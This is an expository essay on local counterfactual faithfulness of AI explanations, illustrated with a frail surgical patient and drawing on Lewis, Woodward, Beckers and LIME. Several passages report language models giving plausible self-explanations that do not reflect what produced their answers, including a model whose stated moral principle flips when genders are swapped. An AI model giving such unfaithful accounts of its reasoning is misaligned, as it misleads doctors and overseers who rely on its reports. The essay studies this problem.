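# Local counterfactual faithfulness: whether an AI explanation holds for similar cases but not for dissimilar ones

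## What the requirement says, and the example of the frail patient

An explanation of one decision by an AI system also implies what the system would decide in other cases. If a bank's software refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, the applicant will expect a different answer after a large enough raise. Local counterfactual faithfulness requires such implications to be true for cases similar to the one explained. It does not require them to be true for dissimilar cases. A counterfactual here is a statement about what the system would have decided if the case had differed in a stated way. Researchers also use the word for the altered case itself.

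Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) used the phrase "local counterfactual faithfulness" in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, which asks what the law needs from an explanation. They wrote on behalf of a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They illustrated the requirement with a loan applicant like the one above and with a frail, elderly patient. They described the patient in only two sentences, so the example needs more detail.

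Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to advise on planned operations. The system processes the record of an 84-year-old, advises against surgery, and gives frailty as the reason. Frailty is a state in which declining body function leaves a person vulnerable. According to The Conversation's *How old is too old for surgery and why*, it matters more than age when doctors decide whether someone should have an operation and an anaesthetic, so surgeons would find the reason plausible.

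A second patient is about as old, has the same illness and is being considered for the same operation, but is much less frail. If frailty was the deciding factor in the first case, the system should recommend operating on this patient. A patient who is only slightly less frail may still be too frail for the system to recommend surgery, and a one-word reason doesn't specify the cutoff.

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. Doshi-Velez and Kortz distinguish between asking which factors mainly shaped a decision and asking whether changing a certain factor would have changed it. If frailty was only one of the main factors, the fitter patient might still be refused because of, say, a weak heart, without contradicting the original explanation. If frailty was decisive, a refusal for an otherwise identical fitter patient contradicts it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation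 Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make the general point that an evaluator has to settle what an explanation claims about the model before choosing a test for it. A patient told "you are too frail for this" will probably take it to mean that frailty was decisive, and a similar case can test that claim.

An explanation also has implications about the details it leaves out. If two equally frail patients differ only in a detail the explanation doesn't mention, an observer will expect the same advice for both. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age. If the model's answer changes between them, age was a determining factor, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In a plain summary of that work, they give the reverse case, from hiring. If a model says it did not use gender or race,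 an observer will predict the same decision when either one changes.

The explanation that the 84-year-old received implies very little about what the system will advise for a 30-year-old with a gunshot wound. The system may well recommend surgery, but it would do so because of the bleeding, so any match with a prediction based on this patient not being frail would be an accident. The comparison is more telling if the 30-year-old is also frail, after a long illness. The first explanation still hardly predicts a refusal, because this patient may die within the hour without surgery, whereas the older patient could go on living with the illness. Knowing that frailty was the reason in the older patient's case doesn't tell us how the system weighs frailty against the risk of imminent death.

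Mayne and colleagues raise a methodological version of the same worry, using an example from earlier research. A model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because of their weights. Someone must then predict whether the model will judge that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help unless that person knows how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, so a wrong guess doesn't show whether the explanation was accurate. Tests on remote cases tend to measure something other than the explanation's accuracy.

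Deciding whether two cases are similar enough is hard, and it requires a measure of similarity. Two patients can be the same age and sex but differ in everything relevant to surgery.

### Two readings of "not for dissimilar ones"

On a weaker reading, an explanation *need not* hold for dissimilar cases. The frailty explanation passes if it is right about the fitter 84-year-old, whether or not it holds for the gunshot wound case. Doshi-Velez and Kortz take a similar view. They expect that an explanation about an elderly, frail patient in a malpractice case might carry over to a similar patient who is less frail, but they do not expect it to carry over to a young cancer patient.

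On a stronger reading, nobody may *present or use* the explanation as if it held for dissimilar cases. This adds a duty for the developers who decide how the system words its reasons, and for the surgeon who reads them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, come close to this reading. They argue that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which means it will fail to match the model on some possible input. They propose asking where an explanation is faithful enough, for instance in a neighbourhood of similar inputs, and then relying on it "with respect to those specific areas or instances only". The weaker reading lacks the restriction expressed by "only". However, Jacovi and Goldberg were proposing a research programme and did not work out which duties people have to one another.

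Neither reading requires the explanation to be false for dissimilar cases. A reason that predicted the system's advice for every patient in the hospital would be unexpected but welcome.

The wording of an explanation cannot control how readers use it, but it can specify a scope, meaning the set of cases to which the explanation is supposed to apply. An example is "for patients of about this age who are considering this planned operation". The word "frailty" alone has no scope, so the reader must supply one. The objection that the stronger reading asks too much of an explanation therefore applies much less to how the explanation is presented than to how it is used.

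An experimenter can check the weaker reading by running the system on similar cases and comparing its answers with what the explanation implied. The stronger reading also needs evidence on where explanations stop working and whether people stop applying them there. The experiments in the following sections bear on both readings.

The requirement relies on a common distinction between local and global explanations. Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, describe a global explanation as one that covers every prediction a model makes. A small decision tree, which a person can read from top to bottom, is its own global explanation. A local explanation accounts for one prediction and perhaps also for what the model does on nearby instances. Local counterfactual faithfulness applies only when an explanation covers those nearby instances, because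 an explanation of the 84-year-old's case that implied nothing about other patients could never be wrong about them. Local explanations may also differ from case to case without being inconsistent. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that one applicant may be denied a loan because of payment history and another because of income.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can have either without the other.

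The frail patient shows why an explanation can so easily be plausible without being faithful. "Frailty" convinces the surgeon because surgeons themselves weigh frailty. Suppose the system relied on age alone and would refuse anybody over eighty. The surgeon would still accept the explanation, and the fitter patient would be refused an operation on grounds that no one had examined. An absurd explanation would at least have put the surgeon on guard. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

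They also conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. People can only judge by looking whether the explanation is plausible. So if a panel of surgeons rates the frailty explanation as excellent, this shows that the surgeons find it plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model.

The problem is worst for self-explanations, the accounts that language models give of their own answers. A language model can produce a fluent medical rationale even if nothing in it influenced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar examples in its training data and then explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. They report the argument that this is tolerable because the textbook account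 helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but they also warn of misplaced trust and hidden biases. Both points seem right, but they apply to different uses of the explanation. A doctor can check the current diagnosis against the textbook without knowing how the model reached it, but textbook reasoning that the model did not follow doesn't help the doctor predict what the model will do with the next patient.

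For that second use, it does not matter much whether the written reasoning helped produce the answer. Mayne and colleagues call that property causal faithfulness. They study a separate one, which is whether the explanation describes the decision process correctly, even if the model wrote it afterwards.

However, no one can read the decision process directly off the model. In its review of the field, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. These proxies can conflict. One common test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation singles out and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. Another deletes those parts and checks whether support for the answer drops. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two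 tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Checking an explanation against similar cases is also a proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kortz stress that it is convenient, because the tester only has to vary the inputs and watch the outputs, so a company can submit to it without giving up trade secrets. But systems that rely on different factors can give the same answers. If the system responded to a note about a walking frame, and nearly all frail patients in the records had one, then "frailty" would predict its advice for most similar patients while misdescribing what it relied on. To tell the two apart, the tester would need a frail patient without a walking frame.

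### Explaining the system and explaining the illness

Local counterfactual faithfulness concerns claims about software, such as "The system advised against surgery because the patient is frail", and not claims about a patient's body, such as "Surgery would harm this patient because the patient is frail". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an influential proposal for explaining automated decisions, states that statements of the first kind describe the decision-maker's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality".

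In *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Carriero, de Hond and colleagues simulated 20,000 hospital patients with suspected kidney disease and trained a model to predict the diagnosis from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. In the simulation, insulin had no effect on the kidneys. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the disease, but the model had no record of diabetes, so insulin became its strongest predictor. A standard explanation method reported this correctly, but the report would be dangerous as medical advice, because stopping the insulin would prevent no kidney disease and would probably make the patients worse.

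In the simulation, older people had a higher risk of kidney disease in the general population, but the model linked higher age to *lower* risk. This happened because the data covered only hospital patients, and the younger ones were more likely to have the disease. The model still performed well, but a reader who applied this link to the general population would wrongly conclude that the risk falls with age.

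A patient who is given "frailty" as the explanation and tries to build up strength is assuming both that the system's advice will change and that the operation will then be safer. Evidence that the explanation is faithful supports only the assumption about the advice.

### Two ways to fail

The explanation can fail for a similar case, when the much less frail patient, alike in every other respect, is also refused. Language models that match patients to clinical trials show a similar failure. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) took patients whom the matchers had rejected, edited each patient's record so that the stated grounds for rejection no longer held, and ran the matcher again. The best matcher changed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%.

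A clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged about 80% of them valid, so flaws in the test explain some of the shortfall. But a matcher that gave fully accurate reasons should still have changed its answer in roughly four out of five cases, and none of the matchers did. The records were synthetic, and the experiment covered only changes from rejection to acceptance.

A system that still refuses when its stated reason no longer applies may have had two sufficient reasons and reported only one, so the refusal does not prove that it invented the stated reason. This makes no practical difference for the fitter 84-year-old, because the explanation still led everyone to expect different advice from what the system gave.

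The altered case can be very similar to the original. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car, in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to do nothing, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The first answer seemed well reasoned, and nobody could have detected the inconsistency from it alone.

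The other failure occurs when someone takes the stated reason as a rule for all patients, and it can happen even when the explanation is entirely accurate about similar ones. A surgeon who has seen the system advise against planned operations for several frail patients may conclude that it advises against any surgery for frail patients, and stop consulting it about those who arrive as emergencies. Or a manager may write the rule into a hospital guideline. The explanation still meets the weaker reading of the requirement, under which it never had to hold for emergencies, but it fails the stronger reading, perhaps partly because of its wording. The system could give the same advice with either "This patient is too frail for this planned operation" or "frail patients should not have surgery", but only the second suggests that the advice also applies to a frail patient with a gunshot wound.

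## Why causal explanations have limits: closest cases and stable relationships

A surgeon who turns "too frail for this planned operation" into a rule about all frail patients assumes that a true statement about what would have happened stays true when further details change. Philosophers have known since the 1940s that it often doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) recounts Nelson Goodman's example of a match that nobody strikes. The match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. Anyone who makes the first claim takes for granted the oxygen, a dry match, still air and more conditions than anyone could list. Goodman wanted to say which background facts a speaker may take for granted. Defining them as the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, which is the obvious answer, is circular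 because the definition uses another counterfactual.

Two later theories address the problem, and each limits causal explanations in a different way. David Lewis compared whole possible situations to find those most like the real one. James Woodward asked how much can change before a relationship stops holding.

### Lewis's closest cases

Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. On his reading, quoted in Arregui (2025), the claim is true if kangaroos topple over in every possible state of affairs in which they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as that change permits. A world in which gravity is also weaker doesn't matter, because it differs from ours more than it has to.

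A possible world is a way things could be. Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, wrote A □→ C for "if A were the case, C would be the case". The statement is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. If there are always some closest worlds where A holds, the statement is true exactly when C holds in all of them.

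The claim "If this 84-year-old had been much less frail, the system would have advised surgery" is about the closest worlds, those in which the patient is much less frail but the illness, the proposed operation and the software stay as they are. The claim is true if the system advises surgery in all of these worlds, regardless of what it would advise if the hospital had bought different software.

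Lewis's account explains why an extra condition can overturn the prediction. Let A be "the patient is much less frail", B "the patient has widespread cancer" and C "the system advises the operation". The real patient is frail and has no widespread cancer. In the closest A-worlds, the patient is less frail but still has no widespread cancer, and the system advises the operation. So "if A, then C" (A □→ C) is true. The worlds where A and B both hold are further away, because the patient there differs from the real one in two ways. Suppose the system advises against the operation in those worlds because it would do little for someone so ill. Then "if A and B, then C" is false, although "if A, then C" is still true. The two statements don't conflict, because they are about different worlds.

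Another detail can reverse the answer again. If the cancer were blocking the patient's bowel and the operation would clear the blockage, the system might advise surgery. Philosophers call such a series a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel. In the encyclopedia's example, a speaker would have won a race if they had been an Olympic athlete, lost it if they had also had a broken leg, and won it if they had also been racing against snails.

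Reasoning through a chain of counterfactuals can fail in the same way. If the patient had been forty, the patient would have been much less frail. If the patient had been much less frail, the system would have advised this operation. It doesn't follow that the system would have advised it if the patient had been forty, because doctors might have had a better treatment for someone that age.

A general rule, by contrast, still holds when a condition is added. If the system advised surgery for *every* patient who was not frail, it would advise surgery for those who also had cancer. Some philosophers think that counterfactuals are general too, within a range of worlds that the conversation sets. One reason is that a counterfactual often stays true when a condition is added. If flipping a switch would turn on the light, so would flipping it and painting it red. Another is that the order of the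 statements matters. After someone has said that a fitter patient with widespread cancer would be refused surgery, it sounds wrong to add that a fitter patient would get it. These philosophers conclude that mentioning cancer widened the range of worlds under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this question as open. The dispute matters less for explaining an AI decision, because both sides agree that the original claim was about a restricted set of cases, and nobody had yet mentioned cancer.

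Chance causes a separate difficulty. Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false because physics leaves some tiny chance of a freak outcome. Language models often generate words partly at random, so the chance of a different answer may not be tiny. Hannes Leitgeb instead counts a counterfactual as true when the outcome would be probable enough, which a tester can estimate by running the model many times. But predictions that are each probable may not be probable together. Ten independent predictions that are each 95% likely have only about a 60% chance of all being right.

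### Woodward's stable relationships

Woodward holds that a relationship explains an outcome if it shows how the outcome would change under interventions on the factors it mentions. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) requires that an intervention on X change Y only through the change in X. In a drug trial, for example, patients who learn that they are getting the drug may recover because they feel hopeful. If they do, the experimenter has affected recovery by a second route, and the trial no longer isolates the drug's effect.

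A barometer reading can predict a storm without explaining it. A falling reading is a good sign of a storm, so someone who sees the needle drop may rightly expect one. But if an experimenter sets the needle high or low at random and nails it in place, storms come and go as before. With software, an intervention like this can be as simple as deleting the note about a walking frame from a patient's record.

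A relationship can be explanatory even if it fails under some interventions. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, in which someone measures how a car's speed depends on the pressure on its accelerator pedal. The relationship may be very accurate on a flat, dry road, but it fails on a hill, in a headwind, or if the driver stamps hard enough to break the pedal. It still explains the car's speed on the flat road, because pressing the pedal a little more or less there would change the speed as predicted. Woodward uses the term "domain of invariance" for the set of changes under which a relationship holds. Even Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism have such limits, since they fail at scales where quantum effects matter.

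At a minimum, an explanation must also cite a factor that could change the outcome if it were different. Men who regularly take birth control pills never become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because stopping them would change nothing. Similarly, "frailty" would not explain the system's advice about the 84-year-old if no change in frailty could alter that advice, even if the system had refused every frail patient it had assessed.

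### Wider ranges and deeper explanations

Above that minimum, explanations differ in depth. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that an explanation is deeper if it stays true under a wider range of interventions, and so answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They use a simple equation for the height of a plant:

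Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser, a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers, and U is everything the equation leaves out. If a gardener changes the water by ΔX₁ and the fertiliser by ΔX₂, the height should change by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. This holds only for some changes. Pouring a season's worth of extra water over the plant on the last day won't make it much taller. A theory of how plants grow would also cover that case, so it would be a deeper explanation.

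According to Hitchcock and Woodward, the most basic way to deepen an explanation is to turn something it treated as background into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height from which an object falls to the time it takes, but it fails for very great heights and on Mars. Newton's laws still work in both cases because they include the planet's mass and radius. Similarly, "The system advised against surgery because the patient is frail" leaves the urgency of the operation in the background. "The system advises against surgery when it rates the operation as riskier than waiting" includes urgency and, if true, would also cover the frail 30-year-old with a gunshot wound.

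A deeper explanation is not always more accurate about the case at hand. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, rough generalisations drawn directly from data often fit their own area better than deeper theories do. So a hospital might do better with the narrow frailty explanation if its surgeons only want to know about similar patients.

For Hitchcock and Woodward, the generality that makes an explanation deeper concerns how the object under study would behave if it were changed, not how many objects the explanation is true of. A description of a neural circuit is no deeper because the circuit occurs in humans as well as snails. Comparisons between patients still count, because the frailty explanation describes the software, and each new patient is a new input to it. The explanation gains depth if it holds for more of those inputs, but not if a rival company's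 software also refuses frail patients.

Hitchcock and Woodward also come close to stating the requirement of local counterfactual faithfulness. They imagine a doctored version of Galileo's law that gives the right answer for the actual height and a few other chosen heights, but the wrong answer for the heights in between. They say it explains nothing, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. To exclude such cases, they suggest requiring a relationship to hold for *all* relevant interventions within some neighbourhood of the actual values. They leave the size of the neighbourhood open.

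### Where each account puts the limits

For Lewis, the limit depends on what we suppose. To evaluate "if the patient had been less frail", we consider the closest possible worlds where that is so. For "if the patient had been less frail and had cancer", we have to consider worlds further from ours. Once we have ranked worlds by closeness, we can tell which ones to consider before we know what happens in them. For Woodward, the limit is a fact about the causal relationship, and people generally have to find it by testing.

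Woodward rejects looking only at the closest worlds. Everybody in England drives on the left, so it is true that if you drove there, you would too. But the pattern is fragile. It would end if the government ordered a change, and a driver who stopped caring about safety might ignore it even without such an order. To see how fragile it is, we have to consider situations quite unlike the actual one.

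The two accounts suggest different experiments on the hospital's system. Under Lewis's account, a tester makes the patient less frail, changes as little else as possible and checks the advice. Under Woodward's, the tester also varies the illness, the patient's age and the urgency of the operation, and records where a change in frailty stops affecting the advice. The weaker reading of the requirement, that an explanation only has to be right about similar cases, calls for testing more than the single closest case but much less than Woodward's full range of cases. Woodward's account better fits the stronger reading, that nobody may use an explanation beyond its limits, because someone has to find those limits. Lewis later moved closer to Woodward's view. His 2000 theory of causation considers a whole range of "not-too-distant alterations" to the cause, which Hitchcock and Woodward note closely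 resembles their neighbourhood.

Many tools for explaining AI decisions look for the closest altered cases, those that reverse the model's output with the smallest changes to the input. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, imagines a loan applicant called Sara, who learns from such a tool that her income and savings were too low and that she was too young. Baron argues that these lists of factors identify real causes of the model's output but don't reliably identify all of them. So if Sara wants to contest the refusal, she can't conclude from a list that omits race that race played no part.

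### Beckers on what must be left alone

People who act on an explanation may disturb something it depends on. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, argues that whoever gives an explanation should therefore also name the variables that it assumes nobody will interfere with. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings depend on income, because they equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. One applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, including an initial deposit of 2,500. The bank refuses the loan because 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 is only 200,000.

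If savings stayed at 25,000, the applicant would need an income of just over 100,000 to get the loan. But savings rise with income. At an income of 85,000 they would reach 28,000 and the total would be 225,000, so any income over 85,000 is enough. This lower figure is more encouraging but easier to misuse. An applicant who hears only "you need to earn a little over 85,000" may conclude that savings don't matter, spend some of them, get the raise and still be refused the loan. Beckers would have the bank add that its answer assumes the same initial deposit and no interference with how savings depend on income.

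Protecting a variable means letting it respond as usual, rather than holding it fixed. Holding savings at 25,000 would itself be an intervention, because it would stop the raise from increasing them.

Beckers formalizes this idea. Values are *weakly sufficient* for an outcome if setting them guarantees it as long as nobody changes any other variable. They are *directly sufficient* if they guarantee it whatever anyone does to the other variables. An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for the loan, since they produce savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. They are not directly sufficient, because the applicant could spend 20,000 of the savings, reducing the total to 150,000. *Strong sufficiency* covers cases between these two. Values X = x are strongly sufficient along a set N of protected variables, which includes the outcome, if setting them determines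 every variable in N whatever happens to the variables outside it. A sufficient explanation is then a pair, (X = x, N). A counterfactual explanation compares two such pairs, with the same N and the same values for any variables held fixed. The pair with X = x yields the actual outcome, and the pair with X = x′ yields a different one.

Beckers proves that these kinds of sufficiency coincide when no input affects another. This is roughly true for a tester who edits a form, since typing in a higher income leaves the savings box unchanged. But if the applicant's income actually rises, their savings may change too. So protected variables matter most to people who try to change their circumstances. If the 84-year-old patient becomes less frail by exercising, their lungs may also improve, and both changes may affect the system's advice. A patient who starts smoking again in the meantime could become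 much less frail and still get the same advice.

For simplicity, Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of how the variables affect one another in the world, but concedes that this knowledge is hard to get. A hospital couldn't name every protected variable, but it could name the ones that patients are likely to disturb.

### Can a defender call every failure dissimilar?

Suppose the system refuses the fitter 84-year-old too, and its developer replies that this patient was never similar because the blood type was different or the patient came in on a weekend. If people can decide what counts as similar after seeing the result, no result can count against the explanation.

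The history of Lewis's theory gives this objection some force. Lewis admitted that similarity is vague but thought this was fitting because "counterfactuals are notoriously vague." They also depend on context. In W. V. Quine's example, someone discussing Caesar's brutality may say that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his choice of weapons may say he would have used catapults.

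Kit Fine raised a harder problem. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like ours than a world in ruins is, so if overall similarity decides the matter, the counterfactual is false. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking what counts toward similarity. It is most important to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then to match the facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then to avoid small violations of the laws. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. This ranking gives the right answer about Nixon, because the short circuit would need a small violation of the laws and would gain only approximate similarity.

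Other cases still caused trouble for Lewis's list. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems true that you would have won if you had bet. That judgement holds fixed how the coin landed, a kind of particular fact that has little weight in Lewis's list, and Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of the case. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives several more counterexamples to Lewis's weights. Michael Morreau has used a theorem about voting to argue that different respects of similarity cannot be combined into one overall ranking without problems.

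Lewis changed the measure so that it would give the answers people already accepted. That is reasonable when describing what people mean by their counterfactuals. But a developer who adjusted the measure to fit the system's behaviour would be assuming what the test was meant to check.

The same problem arises if we talk about stability instead of similarity, because a defender can narrow the domain of a relationship just as easily. Woodward criticises a version of this move, in which philosophers rescue a generalisation by saying that it holds under further conditions, even if nobody can state them. This can rescue almost any generalisation. For example, "All human beings with normal brains speak English with a southern US accent" becomes true if we add the right conditions about where they grew up. With software that always gives the same answer to the same input, a defender can rescue any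 stated reason by adding the rest of the patient's record as a condition, but the reason then applies only to that patient and can't be used to predict the answer for anyone else.

Testers can take away much of this freedom by fixing the measure and the test cases before they run the system. A cautious developer could still choose a tiny neighbourhood, but by Hitchcock and Woodward's idea of depth, the explanation answers fewer questions each time its scope narrows. Once it covers only the patient it was written for, it no longer explains anything by their standard. Under their ban on gaps, a developer also can't keep the patients on either side of a failure and drop the one in the middle, at least for a factor like frailty that runs along a scale. It is less clear what "in the middle" means for patients who differ in dozens of unrelated ways, so someone still has to choose a measure and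 defend it.

The question that prompted the explanation can guide that choice. A patient who asks "What if I were fitter?" wants to know about the same person with the same illness. A surgeon planning operations wants to know about other elderly patients. An auditor may want to compare two records that differ only in race. Weekend admission is irrelevant to all of them unless the system uses it, in which case an explanation that mentions only frailty is incomplete. But questions can be ambiguous, and a company could reinterpret one in its own favour after a bad result, so it helps to write down the question and the cases it covers.

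The most practical reply is to state the background conditions. Woodward argues that the list doesn't have to be complete, which answers Goodman's problem that nobody can list them all. Physicists used Maxwell's equations successfully long before they knew where the equations fail. They only had to know that the cases they were explaining fell within the range where the equations work. Woodward accepts even rough descriptions of that range, such as a political scientist's remark that theories of rational choice work best "where stakes are high and numbers low". A vague description like this can still be useful because, unlike "other things being equal", it gives people something to check. They can usually tell whether the stakes are high without first checking whether the theory succeeds.

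"For planned operations on patients over seventy-five with this illness" passes that test. It leaves some doubtful cases, such as a patient whose planned operation has become fairly urgent, and a wrong prediction about one of those is only weak evidence against the explanation. The much less frail 84-year-old with the same illness is clearly covered, so the developer has to accept whatever the system advises for that patient as evidence about the explanation.

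## How similarity and scope are defined for models

The two 84-year-olds are obviously similar, so the example has not yet needed an exact measure of similarity. Lewis could leave closeness as vague as it is in ordinary speech, but software that produces or tests explanations needs a number or a rule, because it has to compare thousands of pairs whose similarity is less obvious.

Jacovi and Goldberg identified assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One, which they call the Prediction Assumption, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar cases with similar outcomes. Suppose the hospital's system advises against surgery for two patients with nearly identical records. An explanation tool is unfaithful by this standard if it gives frailty as the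 reason for one patient and a weak heart for the other.

The assumption can fail in both directions. If the system refuses everyone with a frailty score of 6 or more, patients who score 5.9 and 6.0 go through the same reasoning and get opposite advice. If the system instead checks the heart first and looks at frailty only when the heart is strong enough, two frail patients whose hearts fall just either side of the cutoff are both refused, but for different reasons. The tool that named a weak heart for one and frailty for the other would then be right. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumption because other researchers were relying on it, and they left whether it is true to later work. They also point out that it is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a single bad pair is enough to disprove it, while a proof would need a huge number of pairs.

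Some researchers define similarity by distance, giving a case less weight the further it is from the one being explained. Others set conditions and count a case as similar if it meets them.

### Similarity as distance

The best-known method based on distance is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains single predictions by any model without looking inside it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and required an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the case explained. The paper noted that this does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate elsewhere, since a feature that matters in one case may not matter to the model in general.

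To explain the advice about the 84-year-old, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the record and runs the system on each one. It gives less weight to copies that are further from the original. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The explanation consists of the numbers in that formula, such as a large negative number for frailty and a small one for a weak heart.

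Formally, the explanation of a case x is the simple formula g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which can rule out any formula with more than a set number of features. L measures how badly the formula matches the model near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a simplified version of each copy, such as a list of which words it contains. The weight of each copy is

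πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy identical to the original has a weight of 1. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. If σ is 2, these weights rise to 0.78 and 0.37. Doubling the width therefore makes the more distant copy count about twenty times as much.

*OptiLIME* (2020) illustrates the effect of width with a wavy curve, y = x sin(x) + 10. With a small width, only the nearest points affect the fitted line, so it follows the curve at the chosen point. With a large width, the line has to fit several waves at once and may not match the curve anywhere near that point.

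The effect also appears in real data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a model on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset and used LIME to explain its predictions for the rest. They halved the kernel width and ran LIME again on the same model and applicants. One in five coefficients changed sign, so a feature that had counted in an applicant's favour now counted against them, or the reverse.

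Choosing the smallest possible width doesn't solve the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the standard version of LIME for tabular data and found that every coefficient shrinks to zero as the width does, and that changing the width makes no difference once it is very large. Between these extremes, coefficients can change sign as the width changes. *s-LIME* (2022) also reports that LIME returned coefficients of zero on a wine dataset at a width of 0.1.

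Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend large widths and are satisfied with the default, but the default is hardly local. In their account, LIME sorts each feature into bins, by default four with equal numbers of people in each, and counts the features on which a copy falls into a different bin from the patient. If k of the d features differ, the copy's weight is exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is the width. They give the default as ν = √(0.75d). A copy that differs from the patient on every feature then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or about 0.51, so it counts about half as much as a nearly identical copy. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives a slightly smaller default, 0.75√d, and still concludes that it "cannot be regarded as truly local". With that width in the same formula, a copy that differs on every feature would have a weight of about 0.41.

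The choice of width matters most near a decision boundary, the line between cases that receive different decisions. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) tested LIME on an artificial model in which only one feature mattered. LIME's results were stable across widths well inside a class, but small and large widths gave significantly different results near the boundary. The width might therefore make little difference for a patient who is far too frail for the operation, but it could make a large difference for a borderline patient, who has the most reason to ask what would change the advice.

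Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the width. *BayLIME* (2020) reported that there was no effective way to find the best setting, and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) and *Green LIME* (2025) describe the question as still open. Part of the difficulty, according to *Green LIME*, is that the width should be small where the model's behaviour changes quickly, but people use LIME because they don't know how the model behaves.

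### What the distance counts

Even with a perfect width, someone has to choose what D measures. Counting the features that fall into different bins is simple, but it ignores how far apart the values are. If one bin holds frailty scores from 4 to 6 and the next holds scores from 6 to 9, then 5.9 and 6.1 count as different, while 6.1 and 8.9 count as the same. Garreau and von Luxburg show that standard LIME gives the same explanation, apart from random noise, to any two cases that share all their bins. Two very similar patients on either side of a bin boundary may get quite different explanations, which would violate Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption.

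Counting changed features also treats all changes to a feature as equal. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe a program that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach whenever the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. For a friend who likes climbing on a hot day, changing the weather to mild or to freezing would alter the choice. Both changes affect one feature, so a method that counts changed features reports both. If the method instead treats mild as closer to hot than freezing is, it reports only the change to mild.

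Texts are harder to compare than weather. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which here depends on how much two lists of words overlap. In the note "The patient is not frail," deleting any one of the five words gives a distance of 1 − √0.8, or about 0.11. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, but it gives the same distance as deleting "the," which changes nothing important. The lists also leave out word order, so "stroke after surgery" and "surgery after stroke" are at distance zero.

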